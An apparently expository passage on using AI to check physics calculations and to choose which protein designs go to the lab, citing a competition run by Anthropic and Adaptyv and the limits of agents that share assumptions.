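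In theoretical physics, a model could redo every calculation in a paper, leaving a physicist to examine only the ones where the answers differ. This would suit well-defined problems with a single final answer. Even then, the check would miss an unsuitable approximation if the paper and the model both used it, because their answers would agree.

Where a claim needs a physical experiment, AI can make validation cheaper mainly by choosing what to test. Torres describes a protein design competition, run by Anthropic and the company Adaptyv, in which an AI model already does this, following a published prompt to select the designs that go to the laboratory. One team had a separate agent review its designs beforehand and found that this helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. Such selection could greatly increase the number of working proteins per test,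 as the AI screen did for the example lab. The organisers would also have to test some rejected designs to learn how many good ones the model discards.
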